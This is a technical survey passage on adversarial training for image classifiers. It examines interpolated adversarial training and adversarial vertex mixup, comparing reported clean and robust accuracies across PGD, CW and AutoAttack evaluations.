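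Pang, Xu and Zhu also tried an adaptive attack, which left robust accuracy at about 57%. Tramèr and colleagues considered it suspicious that knowing the defence helped the attacker so little. Their own adaptive attack on the same network lowered robust accuracy to 43.9%, only 1.4 points above the network's 42.5% without mixup inference. They expected more steps or repeated attempts to lower it further, but stopped because every step required running the network on many blends.

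## Interpolated adversarial training

Mixup raises clean accuracy but leaves a network vulnerable to PGD, while adversarial training tends to make it more robust but less accurate on clean data. Interpolated adversarial training (IAT) combines them by applying mixup to both the clean and adversarial halves of the half-half loss. Lamb and colleagues presented it at a workshop in 2019 and published a longer version in 2022. In their main experiment it recovered about three quarters of the clean accuracy lost to adversarial training, with no loss of robustness under PGD-20. Most later tests confirmed a gain in clean accuracy, but under stronger attacks IAT was always less robust than the network it was compared with.

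### The four steps

For each batch of images, training proceeds as follows:

1. Mix pairs of clean images and their labels, and compute the loss L_c on the blends.
2. Attack each clean image, unmixed and with its original label, using seven steps of PGD.
3. Mix pairs of the resulting adversarial images and their labels, and compute the loss L_a on those blends.
4. Update the weights to reduce the average, (L_c + L_a)/2.

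Lamb and colleagues tried two kinds of mixing. Mixup blends pixels, with α = 1. Manifold mixup uses α = 2 and blends at the input or after the first or second block of layers. The attack moves each pixel by 2 colour levels per step, up to a limit of 8. Running the attack takes most of the computation, so mixing adds very little to the total.

The attack comes before the mixing, so it isn't computed for the blended image the network trains on. Suppose the blend is 70% cat and 30% dog, and the attacks have moved every pixel of both pictures by the full 8 levels. Where the two perturbations have the same sign, the blend keeps all 8 levels. Where they have opposite signs, only 0.7 × 8 − 0.3 × 8 = 3.2 levels remain, and in an equal blend they cancel completely. Lau, Liu and colleagues (2021) point out in *Interpolated Joint Space Adversarial Training for Robust and Generalizable Defenses* that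 the blended perturbation is generally not the one that most raises the loss at the blended image. The network therefore trains on weaker adversarial examples than it could.

It is unclear how much the order of mixing and attack matters. Lau and colleagues compared the two orders using a different attack, which perturbs both the pixels and the image's code in a generative model. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 47.59% when they mixed after the attack and 47.58% when they mixed before it. But their mixing was very weak. At α = 0.1, which they used, about four fifths of the blends are at least 90% one image, compared with one fifth at α = 1, so the order had little chance to make a difference.

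### The original results

Lamb and colleagues used the half-half loss as their baseline. Both networks in each comparison therefore train on clean and adversarial images, and only one of them mixes the images. These are the results at 8/255:

| Dataset and network | Training | Clean accuracy | FGSM | PGD-7 | PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | Half-half loss | 87.68% | 58.13% | 49.03% | 45.13% |
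| | IAT, mixup | 93.55% | 66.17% | 50.12% | 45.11% |
| | IAT, manifold mixup | 93.52% | 64.82% | 49.92% | 44.82% |
| CIFAR-10, PreActResNet-18 | Half-half loss | 85.88% | 51.44% | 42.24% | 39.00% |
| | IAT, mixup | 89.88% | 59.29% | 44.57% | 38.38% |
| | IAT, manifold mixup | 89.70% | 57.52% | 44.22% | 38.20% |
| SVHN, WideResNet-28-10 | Half-half loss | 93.86% | 70.90% | 53.03% | 46.53% |
| | IAT, mixup | 96.53% | 77.92% | 54.26% | 41.60% |
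| | IAT, manifold mixup | 96.62% | 77.70% | 57.39% | 47.21% |
| SVHN, PreActResNet-18 | Half-half loss | 94.73% | 73.22% | 53.00% | 45.60% |
| | IAT, mixup | 96.37% | 76.43% | 52.31% | 45.38% |
| | IAT, manifold mixup | 96.39% | 75.05% | 53.38% | 45.87% |

On CIFAR-10, the WideResNet trained with mixup gained 5.9 points of clean accuracy and lost almost nothing under PGD-20, while the smaller PreActResNet-18 gained 4.0 points and lost 0.6. The clear exception was the WideResNet on SVHN, which lost 4.9 points under PGD-20 with mixup. An earlier method had reached a result similar to the WideResNet's on CIFAR-10, with 93.20% clean accuracy and 50.1% under PGD-7, by searching for a better architecture, but it had to train 9,360 candidate networks.

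IAT's advantage also shrinks as the attack gets stronger. On CIFAR-10, the mixup version of the WideResNet led the baseline by 8.0 points under FGSM and 1.1 under PGD-7, and tied it under PGD-20. On SVHN, it led by 7.0 points under FGSM and 1.2 under PGD-7, but trailed by 4.9 under PGD-20. The trend may continue beyond 20 steps.

The 2022 version adds results on CIFAR-100, where the mixup version raised the WideResNet's clean accuracy from 59.20% to 66.57% and its robust accuracy under PGD-20 from 20.64% to 22.3%. These robustness figures are hard to trust because Lamb and colleagues also report 19.97% robust accuracy for a WideResNet trained without adversarial examples, nearly the same as for the adversarially trained one. When Balaji and colleagues attacked a similar ordinary network on CIFAR-100, even PGD-10 reduced its accuracy to 0.01%. Either the attack was failing on Lamb and colleagues'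 networks or their table contains an error. Their PreActResNet-18 figures look more plausible, since robust accuracy is 0% with ordinary training. On that network, the mixup version raised clean accuracy from 56.51% to 62.18% and robust accuracy from 16.43% to 18.25%.

### Why clean accuracy might rise

Lamb and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that adversarial training may need more images than ordinary training to reach the same clean accuracy, and mixup in effect supplies new ones.

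The second is that adversarial training makes a network's internal features retain too much detail about individual images. To test this, the paper froze the features of several trained networks and trained a small network on them to reproduce random yes-or-no labels for 10,000 images. Random labels have no pattern, so the small network can fit them only if the features distinguish the images well. It fitted 92.08% of the labels with features from ordinary training, 97.00% with features from adversarial training, 64.17% with manifold mixup, and 71.00% with the manifold version of IAT.

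IAT clearly produces more compressed features, but the experiment doesn't show that compression raises clean accuracy. Ordinary training produced much less compressed features than IAT yet gives higher clean accuracy, so some other difference between the methods must matter more.

*Interpolated Adversarial Training* also proves a bound on how much a network's loss can increase from training images to new ones. Mixup can tighten this bound, but it raises the training loss by the same terms, so they cancel on average when the two are added to bound the loss on new images. Any remaining advantage has to come from mixup producing a simpler network, for example one with smaller weights. Some evidence for this comes from a six-layer network trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, where adversarial training enlarged the weights in every layer and IAT avoided or reduced the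 increase.

### The robustness theorem

The main theorem concerns the adversarial half of the loss, L_a. It extends the analysis of ordinary mixup by Zhang, Deng and colleagues from clean images to adversarial ones. Let x̂ᵢ be the adversarial version of training image i, f the network's logit, ℓ the logistic loss and d the number of pixel values. Lamb and colleagues show that

$$L_a\ \ge\ \frac1n\sum_i\ \max_{\|\delta\|_2\le r_i}\ \ell\big(f(\hat x_i+\delta),\,y_i\big)+E$$

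$$r_i=\mathbb E[1-\lambda]\;c\,\sqrt d\;|\cos(\nabla f(\hat x_i),\hat x_i)|$$

Here λ is the labelled image's share of the blend, c is a lower bound on the root-mean-square pixel value, and E stands for the approximation errors. The right-hand side is the average loss when a second perturbation, of Euclidean length up to rᵢ, is added to the first. If E is small, the loss on mixed adversarial examples is therefore an upper bound on a slightly harsher adversarial loss than the usual one.

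As in the result for ordinary mixup, the assumptions are that there are two classes, the network has no curvature and satisfies f(x̂) = ∇f(x̂)·x̂, the images average to zero, and the network classifies every training image correctly. Here, these assumptions are applied to the adversarial images.

The last assumption is demanding because training error has to reach zero under attack. Lamb and colleagues justify it by noting that training error often reaches zero in practice. They also argue that E is small because the labelled image usually makes up most of the blend. Its average share is 75% in their example, where α = 0.5, but their experiments used α = 1, which lowers the share to 67%.

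They conclude from the theorem that adding mixup does not weaken the effect of adversarial training, but an upper bound can't establish that. Plain adversarial training minimises the adversarial loss itself, whereas IAT minimises a larger quantity, and the network that minimises this quantity may have a higher adversarial loss. The bound also stays well above zero, as with ordinary mixup. L_a is only half of what IAT minimises, and the other half contains no adversarial examples.

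### Checks for gradient masking

Lamb and colleagues looked for several of the standard signs of gradient masking, using the PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

- **Transfer attacks.** At a limit of 5/255, the mixup version had a robust accuracy of 54.97% under a white-box attack. On adversarial examples made against the baseline it had 74.98%, and on those made against the manifold version 71.15%. White-box attacks were stronger in every such comparison, as they should be.
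- **More steps.** Going from 100 to 1,000 steps at 5/255 lowered robust accuracy only from 54.58% to 54.44%.
- **Larger limits.** Robust accuracy fell to 21.51% at 10/255, 1.46% at 20/255 and 0% at 50/255.

PGD also beat FGSM in all their experiments. A network with severe gradient masking would probably have failed at least one of these checks.

All of the checks use PGD on cross-entropy, however, and IAT's soft labels could weaken that attack as label smoothing does. Extra steps, transferred examples and very large perturbations may all fail to reveal this, so a network could pass every check and still be much less robust than its accuracy under PGD-20 suggests.

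In the step test, the mixup version was 1.1 points more robust than the baseline at 5 steps but 1.7 points less robust at 1,000 steps. This test used the smaller network and a perturbation limit of 5/255, whereas the main results are for 8/255.

### A thousand steps at the full limit

Balaji and colleagues objected that the attacks in the original experiments were too weak. They trained their own version of IAT and attacked it at 8/255 with up to 1,000 steps and several random restarts. Their baseline was adversarial training without a clean term.

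| Network | Training | Clean accuracy | PGD-10 | PGD-100 | PGD-1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Adversarial only | 83.20% | 43.79% | 42.30% | 42.36% |
| | IAT | 89.47% | 42.60% | 38.42% | 38.49% |
| WideResNet-32-10 | Adversarial only | 86.85% | 46.86% | 44.82% | 44.84% |
| | IAT | 92.57% | 45.01% | 36.6% | 36.44% |

Under PGD-10, IAT lost less than two points of robust accuracy on either the ResNet-18 or the WideResNet. Under PGD-1000, it lost 3.9 points on the ResNet-18 and 8.4 on the WideResNet, where the original results looked best.

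Whether this is a poor trade depends on what else gives the same clean accuracy. One comparison is Balaji and colleagues' own method, which sets a separate perturbation limit for each image. With a ResNet-18, a version that skips the initial period of uniform limits reached 89.62% clean accuracy and 38.08% under PGD-1000, almost exactly the same as IAT. They report that it beats plain adversarial training at any fixed limit, so IAT probably does too on this network, at least against PGD. On the WideResNet, the same version reached 92.62% and 41.11%, which is 4.7 points more robust than IAT at the same clean accuracy.

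### AutoAttack

Four groups have tested IAT with AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. Lamb and colleagues did so in the 2022 version of their paper, which is the nearest thing to a reply to such criticism. Their AutoAttack figures appear to be for the PreActResNet-18, since the clean accuracy they quote alongside them matches that network. The other three groups are Lau and colleagues, Wang and colleagues (2025), and Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021), who wrote *Guided Interpolation for Adversarial Training*. This last group is different from the Chen and colleagues who combined distillation with weight averaging. All the figures below are for 8/255, and those from *Guided Interpolation for Adversarial Training* are for the best saved checkpoint of each network.

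| Test and network | Training | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamb and colleagues, PreActResNet-18 | Half-half loss | 85.88% | 39.00% | 37.44% |
| | IAT | 89.88% | 38.38% | 33.65% |
| Lau and colleagues, ResNet-18 | Adversarial only | 84.15% | 49.85% | 44.71% |
| | IAT | 86.45% | 47.88% | 41.27% |
| Chen and colleagues, ResNet-18 | Adversarial only | 81.72% | 51.05% | 47.25% |
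| | IAT | 90.61% | 41.11% | 36.43% |
| Chen and colleagues, WideResNet-32-10 | Adversarial only | 86.73% | 53.66% | 50.96% |
| | IAT | 95.79% | 50.85% | 11.51% |
| Wang and colleagues, ResNet-18 | Adversarial only | 84.32% | 48.29% | 44.37% |
| | IAT | 83.70% | 40.83% | 35.13% |
| Wang and colleagues, WideResNet-32-10 | Adversarial only | 87.32% | 49.01% | 46.11% |
| | IAT | 88.04% | 48.85% | 42.23% |

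IAT was less robust than its baseline under AutoAttack in all six comparisons, by between 3.4 and 39.5 points. PGD-20 understated this loss every time. Switching from PGD-20 to AutoAttack lowered the baselines' robust accuracy by 1.6 to 5.1 points, and IAT's by 4.7 to 6.6 points in five comparisons and 39.3 in the other.

Lamb and colleagues describe their own loss of 3.8 points as slight, and the 2022 abstract still states that IAT retains adversarial robustness. They also report that IAT did better than the baseline under the Carlini and Wagner attack, with 71.39% accuracy against 65.58%. Both figures are far higher than under PGD-20, so either the perturbations were smaller or the attack was weak, and the results are little evidence of robustness at 8/255.

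The WideResNet that Chen and colleagues tested is the extreme case. It seemed almost as robust as the plain network under PGD-20, and its accuracy was 49.53% under a 30-step CW attack but only 11.51% under AutoAttack. By the last epoch, clean accuracy had risen to 96.55% and AutoAttack accuracy had fallen to 3.87%, while PGD-20 accuracy was still 47.37%. The heavily smoothed network that Fu and colleagues tested failed in the same way. The high clean accuracy should have been a clue, because an adversarially trained network that matches an ordinary one on clean images has probably not learned much robustness.

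This collapse doesn't seem to be typical. Chen and colleagues' ResNet-18 showed nothing like it, and neither did Wang and colleagues' WideResNet, which has the same architecture as the network that collapsed. The two WideResNets differ by only 2 points under PGD-20, although one is moderately robust and the other has almost no robustness, a gap of 31 points under AutoAttack.

### Why the tests disagree

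IAT reduced robustness in all the tests, but the size of the loss varied, as did the effect on clean accuracy. With a ResNet-18, the change in clean accuracy ranges from a gain of 8.9 points to a loss of 0.6. Nobody has varied the training settings one at a time, so any explanation for these differences is partly guesswork.

One difference is when in training the networks are compared. Plain adversarial training suffers from robust overfitting, which cost the plain ResNet-18 in Chen and colleagues' test 4.0 points of AutoAttack accuracy between the best and last checkpoints, while the IAT network lost only 1.3. IAT's deficit in AutoAttack accuracy therefore fell from 10.8 points at the best checkpoint to 8.2 at the last. Its gain in clean accuracy also shrank, from 8.9 points to 5.8, because the plain network became more accurate on clean images late in training.

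Lamb and colleagues trained for 200 epochs and tested early stopping in a separate experiment. Early stopping raised their IAT network's robust accuracy under PGD-20 from 38.38% to 41.42% and lowered its clean accuracy by half a point. In Chen and colleagues' plain networks, robust accuracy under PGD-20 was more than 5 points higher at the best checkpoint than at the last. If early stopping would have helped the half-half baseline about as much as it helped these plain networks, IAT originally matched the baseline partly because the two were compared late in training.

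Weight decay, the penalty on large weights, also varied widely. For the ResNet-18, Balaji and colleagues and Lau and colleagues used 0.0002, Chen and colleagues used 0.0005, and Wang and colleagues used 0.0035. Wang and colleagues' test was also the only one in which IAT lowered clean accuracy. Mixup and weight decay both limit how closely a network fits its training data, so applying both strongly may prevent it from learning enough.

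Weight decay explains much less of the variation in the WideResNet's clean accuracy. Balaji and colleagues used 0.0005, as did Chen and colleagues, yet their IAT networks had clean accuracies of 92.57% and 95.79%, respectively. Wang and colleagues used 0.0007, only slightly more, and got 88.04%. The training schedules also differed. Balaji and colleagues trained their WideResNet for 110 epochs, Wang and colleagues for 120, and Chen and colleagues for 60, reducing the learning rate at epochs 30 and 45.

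Lau and colleagues probably found small changes in both directions because their mixing was weak. If they used α = 0.1 for IAT as well as for their own method, most of their blends were almost unmixed, and their version of IAT was close to the half-half loss. The effects were also similar in size. IAT gained 2.3 points of clean accuracy and lost 3.4 under AutoAttack, while the half-half loss gained 3.0 points and lost 4.3 on a ResNet-18 in Wang and colleagues' test.

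### Mixup or the clean term

IAT adds a clean term to plain adversarial training and also mixes the images. Most of the later tests change both together, but Lamb and colleagues' comparison isolates mixup because their baseline already has the clean term. On the PreActResNet-18, mixup raised clean accuracy by 4.0 points and lowered accuracy under AutoAttack by 3.8 points. If the clean term has roughly the effect that Wang and colleagues measured, the two together would raise clean accuracy by about 7 points and lower robustness by about 8 points. That is close to the gain of 8.9 and loss of 10.8 that Chen and colleagues found for the ResNet-18. On these figures, the clean term and mixup contribute about equally to both the gain and the loss.

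Lamb and colleagues also varied the weight on the adversarial loss, with and without mixup. These are the results on CIFAR-10 under PGD-7:

| Weight on adversarial loss | Clean accuracy, no mixup | Clean accuracy, IAT | PGD-7, no mixup | PGD-7, IAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 84.22% | 88.76% | 42.08% | 44.59% |
| 0.6 | 85.21% | 89.37% | 41.98% | 44.56% |
| 0.5 | 85.88% | 89.88% | 42.24% | 44.57% |
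| 0.4 | 85.85% | 90.11% | 41.58% | 43.52% |
| 0.2 | 87.80% | 89.70% | 41.44% | 35.58% |

Mixup raised clean accuracy at every weight, by more than 4 points in most rows. Even when the clean loss had only a fifth of the weight, IAT was more accurate on clean images than any of the networks without mixup. But reducing the adversarial weight from 0.4 to 0.2 lowered IAT's robust accuracy under PGD-7 by 7.9 points without raising its clean accuracy, while the networks without mixup lost almost no robust accuracy. PGD-7 overstates IAT's robustness, so these results don't show which approach has the better trade-off between clean and robust accuracy.

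Wang and colleagues' results disagree with this. They trained networks with the half-half loss and with IAT on two datasets, and IAT did worse on both measures in all four cases:

| Dataset and network | Half-half loss, clean | IAT, clean | Half-half loss, AutoAttack | IAT, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 87.34% | 83.70% | 40.06% | 35.13% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-32-10 | 89.27% | 88.04% | 44.81% | 42.23% |
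| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 60.87% | 57.04% | 19.17% | 15.50% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-32-10 | 63.75% | 63.21% | 22.98% | 18.89% |

In Wang and colleagues' experiments, mixup lowered accuracy under AutoAttack by 2.6 to 4.9 points and also lowered clean accuracy. Lamb and colleagues measured a similar loss of robustness, 3.8 points, so this loss looks fairly consistent. The drop in clean accuracy is more likely due to Wang and colleagues' training settings than to mixup, because three other groups found that IAT made a ResNet-18 more accurate on clean images than plain adversarial training did.

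Mixup does not necessarily reduce robustness when the training loss has no clean term. When Lau and colleagues applied it to training on their own adversarial examples alone, AutoAttack accuracy went from 47.47% to 47.59% and clean accuracy from 82.75% to 83.08%. The mixing was again weak, which would explain why so little changed. Chen and colleagues trained on a mixture of ordinary adversarial examples and blends that they attacked after mixing, which raised robust accuracy under PGD-20. Neither experiment shows how strong mixing affects AutoAttack accuracy when training uses no clean images.

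Chen and colleagues still consider mixup a poor fit for adversarial training. Mixup trains the network to change its prediction gradually between one image and another, while adversarial training trains it to keep the same prediction everywhere near each image. The researchers illustrate this conflict with a small network trained on images reduced to two dimensions. Its confidence switched abruptly between the two classes with plain adversarial training and changed gradually with mixup. A gradual change is harmless as long as the correct class stays ahead everywhere within the perturbation limit, so this example alone doesn't prove that mixup reduces robustness, though it suggests why the correct class might have a smaller lead at the edge of that limit.

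### Small perturbations and other attacks

IAT looks better against attacks other than the one used in training. Lamb and colleagues also ran a version of AutoAttack that limits the Euclidean length of the perturbation instead of the change to each pixel, and IAT raised robust accuracy from 56.10% to 58.43%. In Lau and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, IAT was more robust than plain adversarial training to small distortions of the image's shape (59.09% versus 45.16%) and to perturbations of its JPEG compression (31.15% versus 26.71%).

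Wang and colleagues found a less consistent pattern under the Euclidean AutoAttack. Compared with plain adversarial training, IAT gained 5.7 points with the WideResNet on CIFAR-10 and 1.9 points with the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. It lost 5.6 points with the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and made almost no difference with the WideResNet on CIFAR-100.

The size of the perturbations may explain the gains. Wang and colleagues' Euclidean limit was 128/255. A perturbation of that size, spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, changes each value by about 2.3 colour levels, much less than the usual 8. IAT also did better against small perturbations in Lamb and colleagues' tests with PGD-20. Its robust accuracy was 82.10% at 1/255, compared with 78.56% for the baseline, and 74.43% at 2/255, compared with 71.46%. It was slightly behind the baseline at 5/255, and at 10/255 its accuracy was 21.51%,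 compared with 25.34%.

Plain adversarial training with a smaller perturbation limit has the same profile. Part of IAT's effect may have a similar cause, since the clean half of its loss has no perturbation and blending weakens the perturbations in the other half. Methods that weaken the training attack directly are therefore natural comparisons for IAT. One of them, friendly adversarial training, had higher clean accuracy and higher AutoAttack accuracy at 8/255 than IAT in all four of Wang and colleagues' comparisons. With the WideResNet on CIFAR-10, for example, it reached 89.65% clean accuracy and 44.73% AutoAttack accuracy, compared with 88.04% and 42.23% for IAT.

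## Adversarial vertex mixup

Adversarial vertex mixup (AVmixup) blends each picture with a more heavily perturbed version of itself, whereas interpolated adversarial training blends different pictures. The label becomes softer as the perturbation grows. In the main CIFAR-10 experiment of Lee and colleagues, AVmixup recovered about three quarters of the clean accuracy that adversarial training loses, and robust accuracy under PGD-20 rose by 12 points. Robust accuracy under the CW loss rose only half as much on CIFAR-10 and hardly at all on CIFAR-100.

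### Adversarial feature overfitting

Adversarially trained networks are far more robust on their training images than on new ones. Lee and colleagues attribute part of this gap to what they call adversarial feature overfitting. Adversarial training needs more data than ordinary training, so some features look much more reliable in the training set than they are. The network relies too heavily on those features and drops weaker ones that would have helped.

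They illustrate this with a model that has two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, and d + 1 independent features:

$$x_1\sim\mathcal N(y,\sigma_A^2),\qquad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1}\sim\mathcal N(\eta y,\sigma_B^2),\qquad \sigma_A\ll\sigma_B$$

The first feature is strong, with an average of +1 or −1 depending on the class and very little noise. The others are weak, since η is well below 1 and their noise is large, but enough of them together can classify well. An attacker who can change every feature by more than η can reverse the sign of each weak feature's average.

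The training set is then assumed to be too small to represent all the weak features correctly. In the sample, c of them look exactly like the strong feature, with an average of ±1 and the small noise σ_A. The other d − c correctly appear weak.

The classifier takes the sign of a weighted sum w·x, with weights that are non-negative and add up to 1. Lee and colleagues judge it by the variance of that sum. They justify this with a theorem about a simpler model in which every feature has the same noise. If ordinary training works with noise σ_s and robust training with a smaller noise νσ_s, their upper bounds on the two error rates are equal, with high probability, as long as

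$$\varepsilon\le\frac{(2\sqrt n-1)(1-\nu)}{2\sqrt n+4\sigma_s}$$

where n is the number of training examples. With n = 100, σ_s = 1 and half the noise, the limit is about 0.4. With equal noise it is zero. Robust classification therefore needs less noisy features.

Back in the first model, let w_B be the weight on each weak feature that the sample shows correctly. The value that minimises the variance in the sample is

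$$w_B=\frac{\sigma_A^2}{(d-c)\sigma_A^2+(c+1)\sigma_B^2}\approx 0$$

and the value that minimises the variance on the true distribution is approximately

$$w_B=\frac{c}{cd+2c+1}$$

Suppose there are one strong feature and ten weak ones, four of which look strong in the sample. The best weights on the sample are 0.2 for each of the five features that look strong and almost zero for the other six. On the true distribution, the five should get 5/49 each, about 0.10, and the six should get 4/49 each, about 0.08. With σ_B = 1 and negligible σ_A, switching to these weights halves the true variance, from 0.16 to 0.08.

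Adversarial training also pushes these six weights to zero. Lee and colleagues take this result from earlier work by Dimitris Tsipras and others. When ε is larger than η, the attack makes each weak feature point to the wrong class on average, so training lowers its weight until it reaches zero, although the variance-minimising weight is positive.

### What the model leaves open

The lowest variance does not always give the highest robust accuracy, because changing the weights also changes the average of w·x. In the example above, let η = 0.1 and ε = 0.15. An attack lowers the average by ε, since the weights add up to 1. With zero weight on the six weak features, the attack lowers the average from 0.28 to 0.13, the standard deviation is 0.40, and robust accuracy is about 63%. The variance-minimising weights reduce the standard deviation to 0.29, but the attack then lowers the average from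 0.19 to 0.04, and robust accuracy is only about 56%.

This holds for other numbers too. If ε exceeds η, the six weak features are on average misleading under attack, so any weight on them lowers robust accuracy, at least while the classifier is still right more than half the time. Adversarial training therefore discards the weak features under the same condition that makes discarding them sensible. If ε is below η, a positive weight is best even under attack, but this can still be hard to see from the sample because the strong-looking features seem much less noisy. The diagnosis holds in that case, but the argument from Tsipras and others no longer applies.

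The model also provides little evidence about deep networks, which build their own features and combine them in nonlinear ways. Lee and colleagues argue that most networks probably suffer from the same problem because their features are intertwined, but they do not measure how much weight any trained network gives to weak features. They propose soft labels, which should keep those weights from reaching zero, but none of their theorems includes a soft label.

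The main empirical evidence for adversarial feature overfitting is a training curve. Over 80,000 training steps on CIFAR-10, a network trained with plain adversarial training began to lose accuracy under PGD-10 after about 40,000 steps, when the learning rate first dropped. With AVmixup, accuracy kept rising. The decline is robust overfitting, and adversarial feature overfitting is one possible cause, but label noise would produce the same curve.

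The three researchers, with Ho Bae, later published another explanation of robust overfitting. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) attributes it to hard training images, which an adversarially trained network can fit only by memorising them. On CIFAR-10, robust test accuracy started to fall just as the network began to fit the 10,000 hardest images. Removing those images from training raised robust accuracy from 51.80% to 53.36% but lowered clean accuracy from 87.19% to 84.70%. When the 10,000 easiest images were removed instead, robust accuracy fell to 49.71%. The two explanations are compatible, since a memorised image may be one whose fragile details happen to predict its label in the training set. But the newer one leads to a different remedy, smoothing the labels of hard images more than those of easy ones.

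### The vertex and its label

For each image x with class y, AVmixup makes one training example:

1. Run ten steps of PGD, of 2/255 each, to get a perturbation δ within the limit of 8/255.
2. Extend the perturbation by a factor γ to reach the adversarial vertex, x_av = x + γδ.
3. Draw a weight α between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and blend the image with its vertex.
4. Blend two smoothed labels with the same weight.

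In symbols,

$$\hat x=\alpha x+(1-\alpha)x_{av},\qquad \hat y=\alpha\,\phi(y,\lambda_1)+(1-\alpha)\,\phi(y,\lambda_2)$$

where φ(y, λ) is the smoothed label with a share λ for the true class. So λ₁ sets the label of the clean image and λ₂ the label of the vertex. The network trains only on the blends. Since the attack takes most of the time, AVmixup costs hardly more than plain adversarial training.

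The main experiments use γ = 2, λ₁ = 1.0 and λ₂ = 0.1. With ten classes, a share of 0.1 for the true class leaves 0.9/9 = 0.1 for each of the others, so the vertex has a completely uniform label. The ordinary adversarial example lies halfway between the image and the vertex. For a pixel that PGD has moved by the full 8/255, the blends look like this:

| α | Change to the pixel | Label on the true class | Label on each other class |
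|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 4/255 | 0.775 | 0.025 |
| 0.5 | 8/255 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| 0.25 | 12/255 | 0.325 | 0.075 |
| 0 | 16/255 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Half the blends have a larger perturbation than the attack allows. A network that matched these labels exactly would favour the true class at every point before the vertex. At the ordinary adversarial example, the true class would be 11 times as probable as any other, a lead of 2.4 logits. But the labels cover only a single line from each image, in the direction that PGD found. AVmixup does not directly train the network on other directions, which a different attack may use.

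Robust accuracy depends heavily on the position of the vertex. In an ablation, Lee and colleagues kept the labels at 1.0 and 0.1 but set γ to 1, so that the ordinary adversarial example got the uniform label. Clean accuracy was 92.88%, but robust accuracy under PGD-10 was 7.43%, compared with 53.19% at γ = 2. This makes sense because setting γ to 1 trains the network to make uncertain predictions at the same perturbation limit used in the test.

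The paper does not explain why the 53.19% is so far below the 62.67% under PGD-10 in its main experiment, which has the same nominal settings and only 0.6 points higher clean accuracy. The 9.5-point difference is nearly two thirds of the main experiment's 15-point improvement over plain adversarial training under PGD-10.

### Results on four datasets

Lee and colleagues used a WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a WideResNet-16-8 on SVHN and a PreActResNet-18 on Tiny ImageNet, always with a perturbation bound of 8/255. They reported CW-20 results only for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

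| Dataset | Training | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 | CW-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 86.88% | 46.34% | 47.35% |
| | AVmixup | 93.24% | 58.23% | 53.63% |
| CIFAR-100 | Adversarial | 61.29% | 25.17% | 22.98% |
| | AVmixup | 74.81% | 38.49% | 23.46% |
| SVHN | Adversarial | 92.40% | 58.22% | – |
| | AVmixup | 95.59% | 61.90% | – |
| Tiny ImageNet | Adversarial | 41.67% | 13.14% | – |
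| | AVmixup | 54.27% | 20.31% | – |

Clean accuracy rose by 3 to 14 points. It came within 2.3 points of an ordinary network's 95.48% on CIFAR-10 and within 3.8 points of its 78.57% on CIFAR-100. The effect was expected to be smaller on SVHN, because simple images suffer less from overfitting in adversarial training.

AVmixup's robustness gains depend on the attacker's loss. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy rose by 11.9 points under PGD-20, which uses the cross-entropy loss, and by 6.3 points under CW-20. On CIFAR-100, it rose by 13.3 points under PGD-20 but only 0.5 under CW-20. The simpler method of label smoothing, with 0.8 on the true class, did better than AVmixup under CW-20 there, reaching 26.15%. Increasing the number of PGD steps from 10 to 20 on CIFAR-10 lowered the AVmixup network's accuracy by 4.4 points, compared with 1.4 for the plain network.

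Even the 6.3-point gain on CIFAR-10 may come largely from the weak baseline. AVmixup's 53.63% accuracy under CW-20 is only 1.4 points above the accuracy of Pang and colleagues' plain WideResNet-34-10 under AutoAttack, a much harder test. This concern doesn't apply to the gain in clean accuracy.

Lee and colleagues also compared AVmixup with TRADES, using the TRADES code for both. AVmixup had 90.36% clean accuracy and 58.27% accuracy under PGD-20, compared with 84.92% and 56.61% for the more robust of two TRADES settings. The attack again used only the cross-entropy loss, so the comparison can't show whether AVmixup would stay ahead under the CW loss.

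The AVmixup paper checks for gradient masking by attacking each network with adversarial examples made against the others. On CIFAR-10, the AVmixup network correctly classified 68.51% of the examples made against the plain adversarially trained network, and 58.23% under a direct PGD-20 attack. The paper concludes that the robustness is real because transferred examples were weaker than direct ones, as expected without gradient masking. As with interpolated adversarial training, this check rules out only severe masking, and CW-20 found more errors than PGD-20.

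However, the same tests give a weak reason to suspect that the AVmixup network's gradients are less useful to an attacker. Examples made against it left the plain network with 72.30% accuracy, compared with about 65% for examples made against the two label-smoothed networks. This gap may also arise because the AVmixup network differs more from the plain one.

### The warning about other attacks

Lee and colleagues themselves noticed the weak CW results. They suggest that training on interpolated data makes a network fit the features seen in training very closely, so AVmixup may resist the attack used in training but fail against others.

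They tested this idea with random noise. Four networks trained with and without ordinary mixup and with and without Gaussian noise, whose standard deviation was 8 colour levels. These are the median accuracies over five runs on CIFAR-10:

| Training | Clean images | Noisy images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.52% | 85.80% |
| Mixup | 95.93% | 88.97% |
| Noise | 92.77% | 92.96% |
| Noise and mixup | 92.56% | 94.85% |

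When the training images were noisy, mixup raised accuracy by 1.9 points on noisy test images and did not change it on clean ones. The resulting network was 2.3 points more accurate on noisy test images than on clean ones. Of the four networks, the one trained with mixup alone did best on clean images, and the one trained with both noise and mixup did best on noisy images.

This supports their explanation only weakly. With clean training images, mixup added more on noisy test images (3.2 points) than on clean ones (1.4). The experiment also involved no attacks, and it mixed different images together. Soft labels are another possible explanation. AVmixup gives all the wrong classes equal shares of the label, which, as with label smoothing, can mislead a cross-entropy attack more than one that uses the CW loss. This effect should grow with the number of classes, and the gap between PGD-20 and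 CW-20 does grow, from 4.6 points on CIFAR-10 to 15.0 on CIFAR-100. But CIFAR-100 also has fewer training images per class, which would increase overfitting, so the comparison doesn't settle which explanation is right. The PGD-20 figures are too high if soft labels are responsible, whereas if the cause is overfitting to PGD, they are accurate for that attack but are weak evidence of robustness to others.

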